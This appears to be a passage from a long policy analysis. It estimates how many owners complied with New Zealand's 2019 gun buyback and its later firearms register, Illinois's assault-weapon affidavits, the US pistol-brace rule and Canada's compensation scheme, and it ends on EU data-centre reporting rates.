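Owners also had two lawful ways to keep a gun. They could have an approved gunsmith permanently alter it, with a subsidy of up to NZ$300, or they could apply for a new endorsement, such as those for professional pest controllers and collectors. Gunsmiths had altered 2,717 guns by 21 December, and another 1,208 applications for alteration were still open in February. The auditors thought the police should have offered alteration sooner, since it began only in mid-September, almost halfway through the scheme. By 13 February 2020, the police had received 1,750 endorsement applications, of which they had approved 611 and refused 117.

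### How many guns the ban covered

The 61,332 guns are those that police had collected or gunsmiths had altered by 13 February 2020. The total excludes guns that owners were applying to keep.

The police made two estimates of the number of banned guns before the scheme began and commissioned a third from the consultancy KPMG. The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners, a lobby group, estimated that there were 170,000. The table shows 61,332 divided by each estimate.

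| Source of N | Low N | High N | Rate with low N | Rate with high N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police, 20 March 2019 | 54,910 | 172,525 | 112% | 36% |
| Police, 2 April 2019 | 60,000 | 240,000 | 102% | 26% |
| KPMG, 7 June 2019 | 56,021 | 173,636 | 109% | 35% |
| Council of Licensed Firearms Owners | none | 170,000 | none | 36% |

These four estimates are not independent. KPMG used the police numbers for rifles and shotguns and differed only in its count of military-style semi-automatics. The council's figure is so close to the top of both ranges that it may well come from the same calculation.

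The police assumed that the ban covered between 5% and 20% of the 758,811 rifles they thought New Zealanders owned, and that range accounts for 97% of the gap between the low and high figures in the March estimate. The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER), which the police hired to check the numbers, had medium confidence in the estimated total of all guns and low confidence in the share that the ban covered. Import records don't use the same categories as the ban, and owners can easily turn a legal gun into a banned one or the reverse.

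The low estimates of the number of banned guns are almost certainly wrong, because they imply that owners handed in more guns than existed. Guns that were already illegal before the ban could explain a small excess. The highest estimate, 240,000, is also doubtful. On 2 April the police rounded the national total up to 1.2 million and applied the 20% to every kind of gun, although two weeks earlier they had assumed that the ban covered at most 2% of shotguns. Without the highest estimate, the compliance rate would be at least about 35%.

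The auditors declined to give a compliance rate. The number collected was at the lower end of the police's estimates, but the auditors had too little confidence in those estimates to reach a conclusion on compliance. John Ryan, the Auditor-General, wrote that for the same reason he could not tell whether the scheme had been good value for money. He recommended that the police find out the level of compliance.

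New Zealand Police decided not to do further work on estimating the total number of banned guns. In *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*, a report to the auditors two years later, they cited NZIER's view that even a large investment would leave the estimate unreliable. That is defensible for the total, but the police had licence holders' names and addresses, and a survey could have shown roughly how many of them had owned a banned gun in 2019. Some would have lied, as gun owners do in other surveys, but the answers would still have been better than choosing a number between 5% and 20%.

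### The guns that police had on record

The police did have records of the guns held under an E endorsement. By 20 February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009 of the 15,037 on record (67%), and another 4,211 were in slower parts of the process, such as dealers' claims and applications for a new endorsement. Owners had therefore given up or declared 95% of the recorded guns, and the police were following up the other 817.

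Some of those 817 were probably mistakes in the files. The police's count of guns under E endorsements had varied from 13,175 to 15,037, and the lower figure is less than the number of guns they eventually accounted for. According to a later police report, an owner could declare a gun converted to an ordinary one and then sell it, after which the police lost track of it. When someone sold a gun that was still in the military-style category, staff sometimes added it to the buyer's licence without removing it from the seller's. The police followed up every lead and corrected their records.

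The great majority of the guns were on no list. Owners surrendered or altered 61,332 guns in total, and subtracting the 10,009 recorded ones leaves about 51,300 unrecorded ones. The police's March assumptions imply that between 41,700 and 159,400 unrecorded guns existed, so the compliance rate for them was between 32% and more than 100%, compared with 95% for recorded guns.

The records may not explain the whole difference, because owners of recorded guns differed in other ways. They had already asked the police for special permission to own such a gun. The police also telephoned them directly about the scheme, which the records made possible. Owners of recorded guns had to expect questions if they didn't hand them in, whereas other owners could keep quiet with little risk. The New Zealand figures don't show how much of the difference came from fear of being caught, and how much from better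 notice or a greater willingness to deal with the police.

The recorded guns help set an upper limit on the overall rate. If owners of unrecorded guns had also come forward with 95% of their guns, there would have been about 54,000 unrecorded guns and 69,000 banned guns in all, and the 61,332 would be 89% of the total. Owners of unrecorded guns had less reason to come forward, so the true rate was very likely lower. A range of 35% to 90% is about as narrow as the evidence allows.

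Late surrenders would change this only slightly. The police ran a second buyback between February and May 2021, after Parliament passed a wider set of reforms. *Estimation of Civilian-Held Firearms in New Zealand* (Okur, 2025), a paper by an analyst at the firearms regulator, cites a police figure of 61,441 prohibited firearms collected and destroyed between 2019 and 2021. That figure excludes altered guns, which owners kept, so the number surrendered after February 2020 was probably in the low thousands.

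### Price, trust and the data breach

The police said they had to set prices high enough to encourage people to take part and low enough to be fair to taxpayers. More than 36,000 transactions led to 18 formal complaints, and the police complaints authority received a handful about underpayment. In a survey of 438 people at 19 collection events, 93% said their experience was positive.

However, the complaints and the survey came only from people who turned up. They would miss an owner who thought 70% of the base price was too low and quietly stayed at home. The condition of the guns handed in is more suggestive, since only 2% were in poor condition. That may mean that few such guns existed, or that their owners didn't think a quarter of the base price was worth the trip.

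Dealers had a harder time than private owners. They received only what their stock had cost them, and many ran small shops without the records to prove that cost. In February 2020 the police were still processing 144 of 517 dealers' claims, including those of the larger businesses. The police had meant to keep dealers out of the collection events, where prices were closer to retail, but failed at first, and about 20% of dealers handed in guns there as personal property.

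The worst damage to trust came on 2 December 2019, 18 days before the scheme closed. An outside supplier had updated the scheme's software in a way the police had not authorised, and a gun dealer could open the records of 436 people. The dealer could see details such as bank account and firearms licence numbers for 34 of them. The police closed the website to the public, and staff entered people's details for them from then on.

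Some owners were still deciding whether to tell the state about their guns when they learned that it could leak the information. The auditors accepted that the breach might have affected public confidence, but pointed out that people kept coming to the events. Attendance was likely to rise anyway as the deadline approached, as it had in Australia, and that rise could easily have hidden a group of owners who were put off. But the breach can't explain much of a large shortfall, because the scheme had already been open for more than five months, and most of the owners who still had their guns must have had other reasons for waiting.

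### The register of 2023

The 2020 reforms also provided for a new firearms register, which opened on 24 June 2023. The Firearms Safety Authority, a branch of the police, ran it. Owners can register for free online or by telephone.

The regulations require owners to register after certain events, called "activating circumstances", which include buying or selling a gun, applying for a new licence, moving house, and being the subject of enforcement action by the regulator. The owner then has 30 days to register every gun they have, including old ones. Owners who have no such event must register by 31 August 2028. The Ministry of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) explains that officials wanted to spread the work over five years and avoid a rush that would overwhelm the call centre, as happened in Canada around its deadline.

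The events also bring owners to the state's attention, because somebody who wants a new gun or a licence has to deal with a dealer or the regulator, who can ask about the guns at home. Licences last ten years, and most owners will have to renew during the five-year period. The Firearms Safety Authority (2026), answering a request for information, expected about 154,000 of fewer than 235,000 licences to expire between 2023–24 and 2028.

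From 24 June 2025, buying ammunition also triggered the duty to register. The regulator learns about the purchase from a form that the seller fills in, so it can find owners who would otherwise never come forward. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for firearms law and a former spokeswoman for the Council of Licensed Firearms Owners, had asked the cabinet to postpone the change until December 2026 to give owners time to gain confidence in the register. Her officials advised against a delay, arguing that it would produce a surge of registrations later and suggest to owners that registering early was not a priority. The cabinet kept the original date.

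The table shows how the register has grown. The 2023 figures come from Scoop's *10,000th Person Signs Up To The Firearms Registry*, the June 2026 figures from New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026), and the August 2026 figures from the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026).

| Date | Licence holders registered | Share of all licence holders | Firearms registered |
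|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 10,044 | about 4% | 47,162 |
| 1 June 2025 | 86,056 | 38% | not given |
| 22 June 2026 | 138,115 | 63% | 683,435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 153,311 | 70% | 715,982 |

The last row probably overstates the number of current licence holders on the register, as the dashboard may include people whose licences have since lapsed. The row has 15,196 more holders than ten weeks earlier but only 32,547 more guns, or about two for each new holder, while earlier registrants averaged almost five. At that earlier average, the added guns would belong to about 6,600 people, and the share would be 66%.

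None of these percentages is a compliance rate, because owners who haven't registered have broken no law until an event obliges them to register or the 2028 deadline passes. A compliance rate would need as its denominator the number of owners whose 30 days have run out, which the regulator doesn't publish. An internal report from November 2023 warned that a "significant proportion" of licence holders were in a category labelled "75 days and over", which presumably means that more than 75 days had passed since the event that obliged them to register. The register was only four months old, and some of these people may not have realised that moving house obliged them to register.

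Registration has run ahead of the official forecast. Officials expected 25% of licence holders to register by June 2025, and 32% had done so by the end of January 2025. New Zealand Police (2025) described compliance as strong and stressed that about 24,000 people had registered before an event required them to. After almost two years, these people made up 29% of registrants but only about one in ten licence holders. The other registrants had registered because of such an event.

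Adding ammunition to the list seems to have made little difference to the pace of registration. About 3,700 to 3,900 owners registered each month in the first two years, and 3,800 to 4,100 each month in the following year, depending on whether people with lapsed licences are counted. Many ammunition buyers may already have registered for another reason. Some may also have stocked up beforehand, although officials found no evidence of this.

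### Owners who stay away

Owners can postpone registration by avoiding the events that trigger it. One person told the ministry's review of the register that people were putting off buying guns for as long as possible, and others worried about the effect on dealers' sales. The responses don't show how common such delays were, since only 35 of the 103 came from the firearms community, 18 of them from dealers.

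Others have given up their licences. Surrenders rose from 832 in the year to June 2023 to 2,208 in the eleven months to May 2025. People who surrender a licence have to account for all their guns, so these owners have mostly left the system lawfully. Owners who let a licence expire and keep their guns are a bigger problem, because they are no longer counted as licence holders. The number of active licences fell by about 16,000, from about 234,600 in 2023 to 218,271 in August 2026. If some of the people who left still have guns, the share of licence holders on the register overstates compliance.

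Opponents of the register most often cite distrust of the police. In Scoop's *Firearm Registry Is An “Expensive Illusion" Of Safety*, a critic cites the owners' council's annual survey, in which respondents rated their trust in the police to keep register data secure at 1.3 out of 10. These respondents are probably more hostile than the average licence holder. The critic also says that the police recorded 492 privacy breaches in the year to July 2024, up from 281 the year before, and that many involved the register. The ministry's review, however, found that the regulator met government privacy standards.

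The distrust may be real but have little effect on who registers. An owner who rates their trust in the police at 1.3 out of 10 still has to register within 30 days of applying for a new licence, and refusing puts the licence at risk. Distrust could have more effect on what people put on the form, since the owner decides how many guns to list.

### Registered guns against the expected total

Okur estimated how many guns there should be by taking the figure of about one million from Thorp's 1997 review, adding lawful imports since then, and subtracting the guns destroyed in the buyback. The result is 1,577,553 guns at the end of 2024, or 1,561,777 after an allowance for guns that are no longer usable. Earlier estimates for various years ranged from 960,000 to 1.6 million.

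The 715,982 registered guns are 45% of Okur's main figure for the total. The register grew by about 17,000 guns a month between September 2025 and August 2026. At that pace it would hold about 1.12 million by the deadline, close to the 1.1 million that the police project for mid-2028. The police expect 1.1 million once every licence holder has registered, but that is only about 70% of Okur's total and would leave some 460,000 guns unregistered.

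Much of the gap probably comes from an error in the estimate. Okur takes 1% off the final total once to allow for losses, citing American research, but that research found that about 1% of guns go out of use *each year*. Applying that rate every year since 1997 would reduce Thorp's million guns to about 762,000 and the later additions from 578,000 to about 506,000, for a total of roughly 1.27 million. On that basis, the register already holds 56% of the country's guns and would reach 88% by the deadline.

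That would still leave about 150,000 guns unaccounted for. Some are held by people without a licence, who can't lawfully register them. Others belong to licence holders who will list only part of what they own. The missing guns also include semi-automatics that owners kept in 2019. If the council's figure of 170,000 was right, more than 100,000 banned guns stayed in private hands, and nobody can register one without admitting to a crime. A failed surrender scheme can therefore make a later register less complete, so the missing guns may not show that owners are refusing to register.

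### The Arms Act 2026

McKee opposed the register and wanted to replace the 1983 Act altogether. Parliament replaced the Act with the Arms Act 2026, passed in July, and most of the new law took effect on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand's new firearms laws take effect* (2026). The register survived because her party, ACT, could not persuade its coalition partners to drop it. In a November 2025 explainer, Dirga quotes her saying that ACT could either "die in a ditch" over the register and semi-automatics or accept getting most of what it wanted.

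The new law has moved licensing and registration from the police to an independent regulator, Firearms Safety and Education New Zealand, although the police still supply its corporate services. If distrust of the police kept owners from registering, registration should now speed up. An increase wouldn't be clear evidence of this, however, because licence renewals are due to peak at about the same time and would raise registrations anyway.

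Other changes limit what the register records. According to the New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026), the regulator may no longer include information in the register that the regulations don't require. From February 2028, staff of pest-control organisations will be able to share restricted guns for less than seven days at a time without updating the register. Both changes are small, but the second will save a lot of paperwork for staff who share the same rifle every week.

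The regulator also gains the power to issue infringement notices for minor breaches. Previously, the choice was often between a warning and a much heavier measure, such as taking away a licence. The new power could matter a lot in 2028, when tens of thousands of people may miss the deadline. The Ministry of Justice's *Parliament passes new firearms laws* (2026) lists no change to that deadline.

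## Gun declarations since 2020: Illinois, pistol braces and Canada's ban

Since 2020, Illinois, the United States government and Canada have each asked owners to declare certain guns they already had. In Illinois, perhaps 6% of affected owners did so. Federal officials received applications for at most 9% of the pistols they wanted registered. Canada offered money, and owners declared about 40% of the banned guns, by the government's own estimate. In all three cases, opponents were challenging the rule in court as the deadline approached, which gave owners a reason to wait.

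### Illinois's sworn disclosure

Illinois banned the sale of assault weapons in January 2023, six months after a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park. Existing owners could keep their guns if they filed an "endorsement affidavit", a sworn online statement, with the Illinois State Police by 1 January 2024. They had to give each gun's make, model, calibre and serial number, and declare certain attachments and .50-calibre ammunition, but not large magazines. After the deadline, possessing an undeclared gun was a misdemeanour for a first offence and a felony for later ones.

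By the end of December 2023, 29,357 people had filed disclosures with the Illinois State Police. They declared 68,992 firearms, 42,830 attachments and 528 entries for ammunition, a total of 112,350 items. The total overstates the number of guns because almost 40% of the items were attachments. Filers declared an average of 2.35 guns each.

The 1.22% rate is these people's share of all 2.4 million holders of a state firearm owner's card, most of whom probably had nothing to disclose. The 6% estimate assumes that a fifth of cardholders had a covered gun. That share may be too high for Illinois, because Cook County, which includes Chicago, had banned such rifles years earlier. If only a tenth had one, compliance was 12%. Compliance could have reached 50% only if no more than 2.4% of cardholders had one, which is hard to believe.

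Courts ruled both ways on the Illinois law. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in August 2023, and the US Supreme Court refused to block it on 14 December, less than three weeks before the deadline. Most of the state's county sheriffs had said they would not look for undeclared guns. In November 2024, federal judge Stephen McGlynn ruled the law unconstitutional after a trial, but an appeals court let the state keep enforcing it during the appeal. McGlynn's ruling gave owners who had ignored the deadline a legal argument, but it came after others had already given the police a list of their guns.

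### The federal rule on pistol braces

A stabilising brace fits on the back of a large pistol and straps to the shooter's forearm. Many people press it against the shoulder instead, which makes the pistol work much like a short rifle. Since 1934, federal law has required owners of short-barrelled rifles to register them and pay a $200 tax. For years the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had told manufacturers that a brace did not turn a pistol into a rifle, but in January 2023 it issued a rule that classified most braced pistols as short-barrelled rifles.

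Owners had until 31 May 2023 to apply for registration without paying the tax. They could also comply by removing the brace and making sure nobody could reattach it, fitting a longer barrel, destroying the gun or handing it in. Possessing an unregistered short-barrelled rifle carries up to ten years in prison.

The ATF received 255,162 applications by the deadline. It had estimated there were about 3 million braces, and possibly as many as 7 million. The Congressional Research Service had cited unofficial estimates of 10 to 40 million.

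| Source of N | Braces in circulation | Applications as a share of N |
|---|---|---|
| ATF, main estimate | 3 million | 8.5% |
| ATF, upper estimate | 7 million | 3.6% |
| Congressional Research Service, low | 10 million | 2.6% |
| Congressional Research Service, high | 40 million | 0.6% |

The highest estimate is implausible, since it would mean one brace for every nine or ten guns of any kind in the country. All four estimates also count braces, but the duty to register applied to pistols with a brace attached, not to spare braces.

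Even the 8.5% understates compliance, perhaps by a lot, because an owner could obey the rule by throwing the brace away without telling the ATF. Law-abiding owners who did not care much about the brace had good reason to do this. Registration took much more effort, since applicants had to send fingerprints and a photograph, and a registered short-barrelled rifle is subject to extra restrictions, such as needing permission to take it to another state.

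When the deadline came, some owners also had no duty to register. On 23 May 2023 a federal appeals court blocked the rule for the people challenging it, and soon confirmed that its order covered members of the Firearms Policy Coalition, one of the plaintiffs. Other courts protected members of other gun-rights groups. Anyone could join such a group, so the number of exempt owners is unknown.

A judge in Texas suspended the rule nationwide in November 2023, and another struck it down in June 2024. The government dropped its appeal in July 2025. Owners who had registered were then on a federal list for guns that other people could again own without registering. Their one benefit, the waived tax, also lost its value when Congress cut the tax on short-barrelled rifles to zero from January 2026. NRA-ILA (2026) reported in October that the ATF would suspend enforcement of large parts of the 1934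 law. If that includes the rules on short-barrelled rifles, owners who ignored the 2023 deadline face even less risk of enforcement.

### Canada's ban and paid declaration

On 1 May 2020 the Canadian cabinet banned about 1,500 models of firearm, including the AR-15 and the Ruger Mini-14, by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. Two further bans followed in December 2024 and March 2025, according to the RCMP's *2025 Commissioner of Firearms Report* (2026), and the list now has more than 2,500 models. An amnesty protected existing owners from prosecution, but they could no longer sell the guns in Canada or use them, except in narrow cases such as Indigenous hunting.

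The government promised compensation but took almost six years to offer it to individuals. According to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026), owners could declare their guns online or by post between 19 January and 31 March 2026. Officials would check the declarations, and the police or a mobile unit would then collect the guns. Owners who did not declare had until 30 October to deactivate their guns at their own expense, export them or surrender them without compensation.

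Owners therefore had to give up their guns but did not have to declare them, so the share of guns declared measures participation in the scheme and is not strictly a compliance rate.

Participation rose late, as it had in California and Connecticut. A week before the close, the count was just over 51,000, according to CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026). The minister, Gary Anandasangaree, confirmed a final figure of 67,649 guns from 37,869 owners, or 1.8 each, according to the Western Standard, a conservative news site. About a quarter of the declarations came in the last week or so. Officials kept processing applications from people who had had technical problems, and by 9 June the total was 68,793.

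### Why press reports gave both 39% and "about half"

The two figures are based on the same number of declarations but different totals. CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026), a Canadian Press story, compared the declarations with the 136,000 guns that officials had budgeted for. The 39% is a share of 175,000, an estimate of all the guns the bans covered.

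Neither figure is ideal. The 136,000 is a budget assumption, and the government's later estimate was higher. The 175,000 seems to include guns held by businesses, which had a separate scheme. Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared* reported an official answer to Parliament that put the total at about 180,000 guns, of which individuals held 166,555. By that count, individuals declared 41% of their banned guns.

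| N | What it counts | Guns declared by individuals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136,000 | Guns the government budgeted for | 67,649 | 50% |
| 166,555 | Official estimate, individuals only | 68,793 | 41% |
| 175,000 | Official estimate, probably including businesses | 67,649 | 39% |
| 518,000 | Industry estimate, 2020 ban only, including businesses | 68,793 | 13% |

*Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back Program* (Giswold and Stanton, 2021), a report by Parliament's budget office, compared the government's estimate of about 150,000 firearms covered by the 2020 ban with the industry estimate of 518,000, from the Canadian Sporting Arms and Ammunition Association. The office could not fully reconcile the two.

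Nearly all of the disagreement was about guns that owners did not have to register. Some of the banned models had been "restricted", so owners had to register them, while the others had been "non-restricted" and exempt from registration since 2012. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) counted 110,292 formerly restricted guns. It estimated that there were 39,708 non-restricted ones by taking open-source records from 2012 and adding 25% for market growth. The industry association instead surveyed importers about their past permits and got a figure about ten times as high.

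Both methods are biased. The 25% is a guess at eight years of sales, and the estimate leaves out any gun missing from the 2012 records. The survey of import permits includes guns that owners later scrapped or exported. It also came from an association whose members stood to gain from a large compensation budget, though that doesn't make its count wrong.

Claims by businesses suggest that the government's estimate was too low. The official figures leave about 13,400 guns for businesses (180,000 minus 166,555). By 8 June 2026 businesses had claimed 74,073, more than five times that number, although officials may reject some claims. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* reports this count and cites the department's progress page. Rebel News is a partisan outlet that opposes the ban. The government had also underestimated the first round. It expected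 about 9,000 guns from businesses, but the Government of Canada's *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* reported claims for 12,195.

If the government underestimated individuals' unregistered guns as badly as it did shops' unsold stock, individuals declared only about 15% of their banned guns. The industry's figure would give a similar result. The error for shops does not prove a similar error for individuals, because shop stock is different from guns in homes, but the official 41% is better treated as an upper estimate.

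Public Safety Canada's June statement, *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), combined the two schemes and reported more than 142,000 guns "declared, collected, or destroyed". That is 79% of 180,000, but the rate is meaningless because businesses alone claimed five times their share of that 180,000.

### The guns the state already had on record

The government knew the name and address of every owner of a formerly restricted gun, so no estimate of N is needed. The published totals do not separate these guns from the others, but even if all 68,793 declared guns had been formerly restricted, owners would have declared only 62% of the 110,292 on record. Leaving 9,000 guns out of the total to account for businesses raises this to 68%. At least three in ten of the guns on record therefore went undeclared, though this includes any that owners had already surrendered, exported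 or deactivated during the six-year amnesty.

In New Zealand, owners had given up or declared 95% of the recorded guns within two months of the deadline. The New Zealand and Canadian governments both knew who had the guns and offered to pay for them. But New Zealand kept its deadline, while Canada moved the end of its amnesty from April 2022 to October 2023, then October 2025 and then October 2026.

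The table makes a rougher version of the same comparison by province. It compares the number of declarations in the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) with the number of banned guns on the federal register, calculated from the provincial percentages that Giswold and Stanton published.

| Province | Declared guns, all kinds | Banned guns on the register (approximate) | Declared as a share of registered |
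|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 9,801 | 8,600 | 113% |
| British Columbia | 15,600 | 19,400 | 80% |
| Manitoba | 2,442 | 3,200 | 75% |
| Ontario | 27,487 | 44,300 | 62% |
| Alberta | 7,334 | 21,600 | 34% |
| Saskatchewan | 1,255 | 4,300 | 29% |

Each percentage is an upper limit on the share of registered guns that owners declared, because the declarations include unregistered guns. Quebec's figure exceeds 100% for that reason. Quebec is the only one of these provinces whose government supported the scheme, and it had its own register of long guns.

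Opposition from a provincial government does not seem to matter much by itself. Ontario and Manitoba also declined to support the scheme, but their shares were about twice those of Alberta and Saskatchewan, which had gone further and passed laws regulating how municipalities and private firms could take part. The Government of Canada's *Firearm collection timeline in Canada* (2026) gave no dates for Alberta or Saskatchewan and told residents to check whether provincial law might limit their participation, so owners there might reasonably have doubted that anyone would collect their guns. They may also have been more hostile to the ban to begin with, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

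### Why owners did not declare

Ignorance explains little here, unlike in the American drone programme, because the government notified every firearms licence holder directly. Distrust is a more likely explanation. Research by the Privy Council Office, which supports the cabinet, had indicated that gun owners were unlikely to see the government as a credible messenger, according to the Western Standard. A 2023 study for Public Safety Canada found that owners often thought the ban wasteful because it did nothing about smuggled guns.

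Some owners were presumably waiting for the courts. On 19 March 2026, 12 days before declarations closed, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge by the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights and others. But waiting meant giving up compensation. Businesses received about $1,800 a gun in the first round ($22 million for 12,000 guns; Public Safety Canada, *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens*, 2026). An individual who expected the same amount, and thought the challengers had a one in three chance of winning, would do better by waiting only if keeping the gun was worth more than $5,400 to them.

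Few rifles are worth that much. Most owners who did not declare their guns probably had other reasons too, such as objecting to the ban in principle or expecting a second offer of compensation. Some may have intended to keep their guns whatever the court decided. Others may have doubted they would be paid, since the government accepted declarations mainly in the order they arrived and only while money lasted.

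### Collection, police refusals and the Supreme Court

Collecting the guns was harder to organise than having owners declare them, because the federal government needed local police. An early pilot had collected only 25 guns, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026). *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, another Rebel News article by Gunn Reid, quotes a November 2026 answer in which Public Safety Canada named just five collection partners: the province of Quebec, the Winnipeg and Waterloo police, and the municipalities of Halifax and Cape Breton. They had agreed to take up to 12,836 guns, about a fifth of the 60,000 that owners outside Alberta and Saskatchewan had declared. Most of the country's large municipal forces were not among them, so the RCMP and mobile units had to collect the rest.

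The department refused to give Parliament a count of the guns it had collected until the programme ended, but payments allow a rough estimate. Rebel News found entries in federal spending records for $0.9 million to individuals in June and $58.4 million at the end of September. If the two entries do not overlap, they would cover about 33,000 guns at $1,800 each, or nearly half of those declared. The government had planned to finish by October, and late that month the minister said the programme was nearing its end.

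On 9 June the government extended the amnesty again, this time until 90 days after the Supreme Court's ruling. In *REMINDER*, the Coalition's Wilson (2026) told owners on 30 October that they could let the old date "come and go without worry". The extension came after declarations had closed, so it can't have caused the low participation, but it benefited people who had guessed that the deadline would move.

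The court heard the case on 9 and 10 November 2026. The challengers had lost in the Federal Court in 2023 and before a unanimous appeal court in 2025, according to Global News' *Supreme Court of Canada begins to hear arguments on feds firearms ban*. The main issue is whether the cabinet could lawfully ban guns that some people used for hunting and sport. The judges reserved their decision, which observers expect in 2027. According to Rebel News' *‘We’ll hold the line’*, Wilson said the government had asked for any ruling against it to take effect after 12 months so that it could pass a new law. Owners who kept their guns may therefore face another ban even if the challengers win.

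### Does registration lead to confiscation?

Opponents of gun registers often argue a government that knows who owns which guns can later ban and confiscate them. Canada is a good test of this argument because it had registered only some of the guns it banned in 2020.

Part of the claim is correct. The 110,292 formerly restricted guns were about 80% of all the restricted rifles in Canada, according to Public Safety Canada's notes. Someone who had registered such a rifle, as the law required, was therefore very likely to see the state ban it, and the state knew where it was. There was a smaller precedent after a 1994 order banned several models. The RCMP wrote to owners asking them to hand in their guns voluntarily, and the government paid for 47, according to an answer on openparliament.ca.

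But the register did not determine which guns the cabinet banned. The 2020 order also covered the Mini-14 and other rifles that the state could not trace, and New Zealand banned most semi-automatics though it had hardly any of them on record. Most registered guns in Canada remained legal to own. The RCMP's register held 1,253,010 firearms at the end of 2025, about 11 times the number of formerly restricted guns in the 2020 ban. Most of the others are handguns. The government stopped people from selling handguns to each other in 2022 but let existing owners keep them.

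The Canadian government had also not taken the guns by force by December 2026. The amnesty still protected owners, including those who had ignored the offer of compensation. When a Conservative MP asked whether police would go door to door, Anandasangaree did not rule it out, replying that the programme was voluntary but owners had to obey the law.

If the court upholds the ban and the amnesty ends, police could compare the register of formerly restricted guns with the records of guns that owners had surrendered, exported or deactivated, and visit the remaining owners, including AR-15 owners who had registered as the law required. They could not do this for most formerly non-restricted rifles, so the owner of an undeclared Mini-14 would probably not be found unless police came across the gun for some other reason.

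Owners may decide not to register because they think a later government might confiscate guns, starting with those on the list, even if they don't believe the current one plans to. Connecticut and New York let owners keep the rifles they registered in 2013, but future legislatures could change that. Canadian owners of restricted rifles were in the same position until the ban of May 2020.

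## Registration of equipment that businesses already own

Most of the owners in the earlier cases were individuals with a rifle or a drone at home. Businesses should be easier to reach, since they have premises, accounts and suppliers that a government can check. But they also have commercial secrets to protect and lawyers to help them do it. Canadian gun shops came forward with far more banned guns than officials expected, but they were claiming compensation, which most mandates on businesses don't include.

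Governments have rarely measured how many businesses complied. About 35% of data centres in the European Union reported, and about 30% of cryptocurrency miners in Russia registered, but these percentages compare official counts with doubtful estimates of the total. A lawsuit stopped an American survey of miners before it could produce a compliance rate. Nobody seems to have calculated a rate for three older American duties covering underground tanks, transformers and dangerous pathogens.

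### Data centres in the European Union

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires the owner or operator of a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing power to report every year to a European database. The duty covers sites that were already running. Operators report each site's power, floor area, electricity and water use, waste heat and renewable energy, but do not list individual machines. Reports on 2023 were due by 15 September 2024, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide by the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA).

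The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by EY and two research institutes, counted 770 data centres that had reported by June 2025, nine months after the deadline. It estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, so 35% had reported.

The consultants' estimate of the total came partly from Data Center Map, an online directory that operators join voluntarily, and partly from industry associations and other contacts. It covers sites of every size because the consultants found no figures on how many were above 500 kW. They wrote that this made it infeasible to calculate a more accurate success rate. The 770 sites include 101 below 500 kW, most of them in Germany, where national law sets the threshold at 300 kW. The table shows how much the rate depends on the treatment of small sites.

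| Data centres that reported | Assumed number that had to | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 770, all sizes | 2,199, all sizes | 35% |
| 669, leaving out those known to be under 500 kW | 2,199, if all are above the threshold | 30% |
| 608, counting only those known to be over 500 kW | 2,199, if all are above the threshold | 28% |
| 608, counting only those known to be over 500 kW | 1,100, if half are above the threshold | 55% |

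Dutch figures provide a check on the consultants' estimates. TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* gives 186 Dutch data centres of 500 kW or more in late 2025, while the consultants estimated 192 of all sizes. Their sources had apparently missed most small sites, so nearly all of the 192 were large enough to have to report. Between 39 and 75 of the 85 Dutch sites that reported were above the threshold, so the Dutch reporting rate was between 21% and 40%, compared with the consultants' 44%. If their estimates for other countries have the same bias, about 30% is the best figure for the EU as a whole and 55% is much too high.

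Rates varied widely between countries. On the consultants' figures, 73% of data centres reported in Germany and 50% in France, but only 15% in Ireland, 13% in Italy and 7% in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable data, but they had only 173 of the estimated 2,199 sites, and leaving them out raises the EU rate only from 35% to 38%. In some places operators had no way to comply. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and certification company, reported that three countries had not yet appointed the official who gives operators access to the database.

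Penalties may explain more. By early 2025 only six of the 27 countries had passed the national laws that the directive required, and only Germany and the Netherlands had included penalties. In those two countries combined, 65% of the estimated sites reported, compared with 23% in the other 25. Much of that gap is due to Germany, where a lower threshold added small sites to the count. France, which is not on Dietrich's list of countries with penalties, reached 50%.

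### Why operators did not report

The best-documented reason for not reporting is that companies wanted to keep their data confidential. The Commission had promised to keep each site's data confidential, but Dutch law required publication, and the Dutch authorities put every reporting form online. Dietrich wrote that several large hyperscalers then refused to give their data to the database or to their landlords, and told landlords not to report on any building where they were the only tenant.

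It is unclear whether data-centre operators in the Netherlands broke the law by withholding data. Swertz (2026), in a presentation on Dutch data-centre statistics, blamed the low response in 2024 on the publication of individual sites' data and the lack of an obligation to report. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that operators were obliged to report but could leave out confidential business information, as its forms had stated. Members of parliament had asked about Google and Microsoft. On the government's reading, both companies had done what it asked, although they had supplied little data, according to a note from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, the economics and climate ministry.

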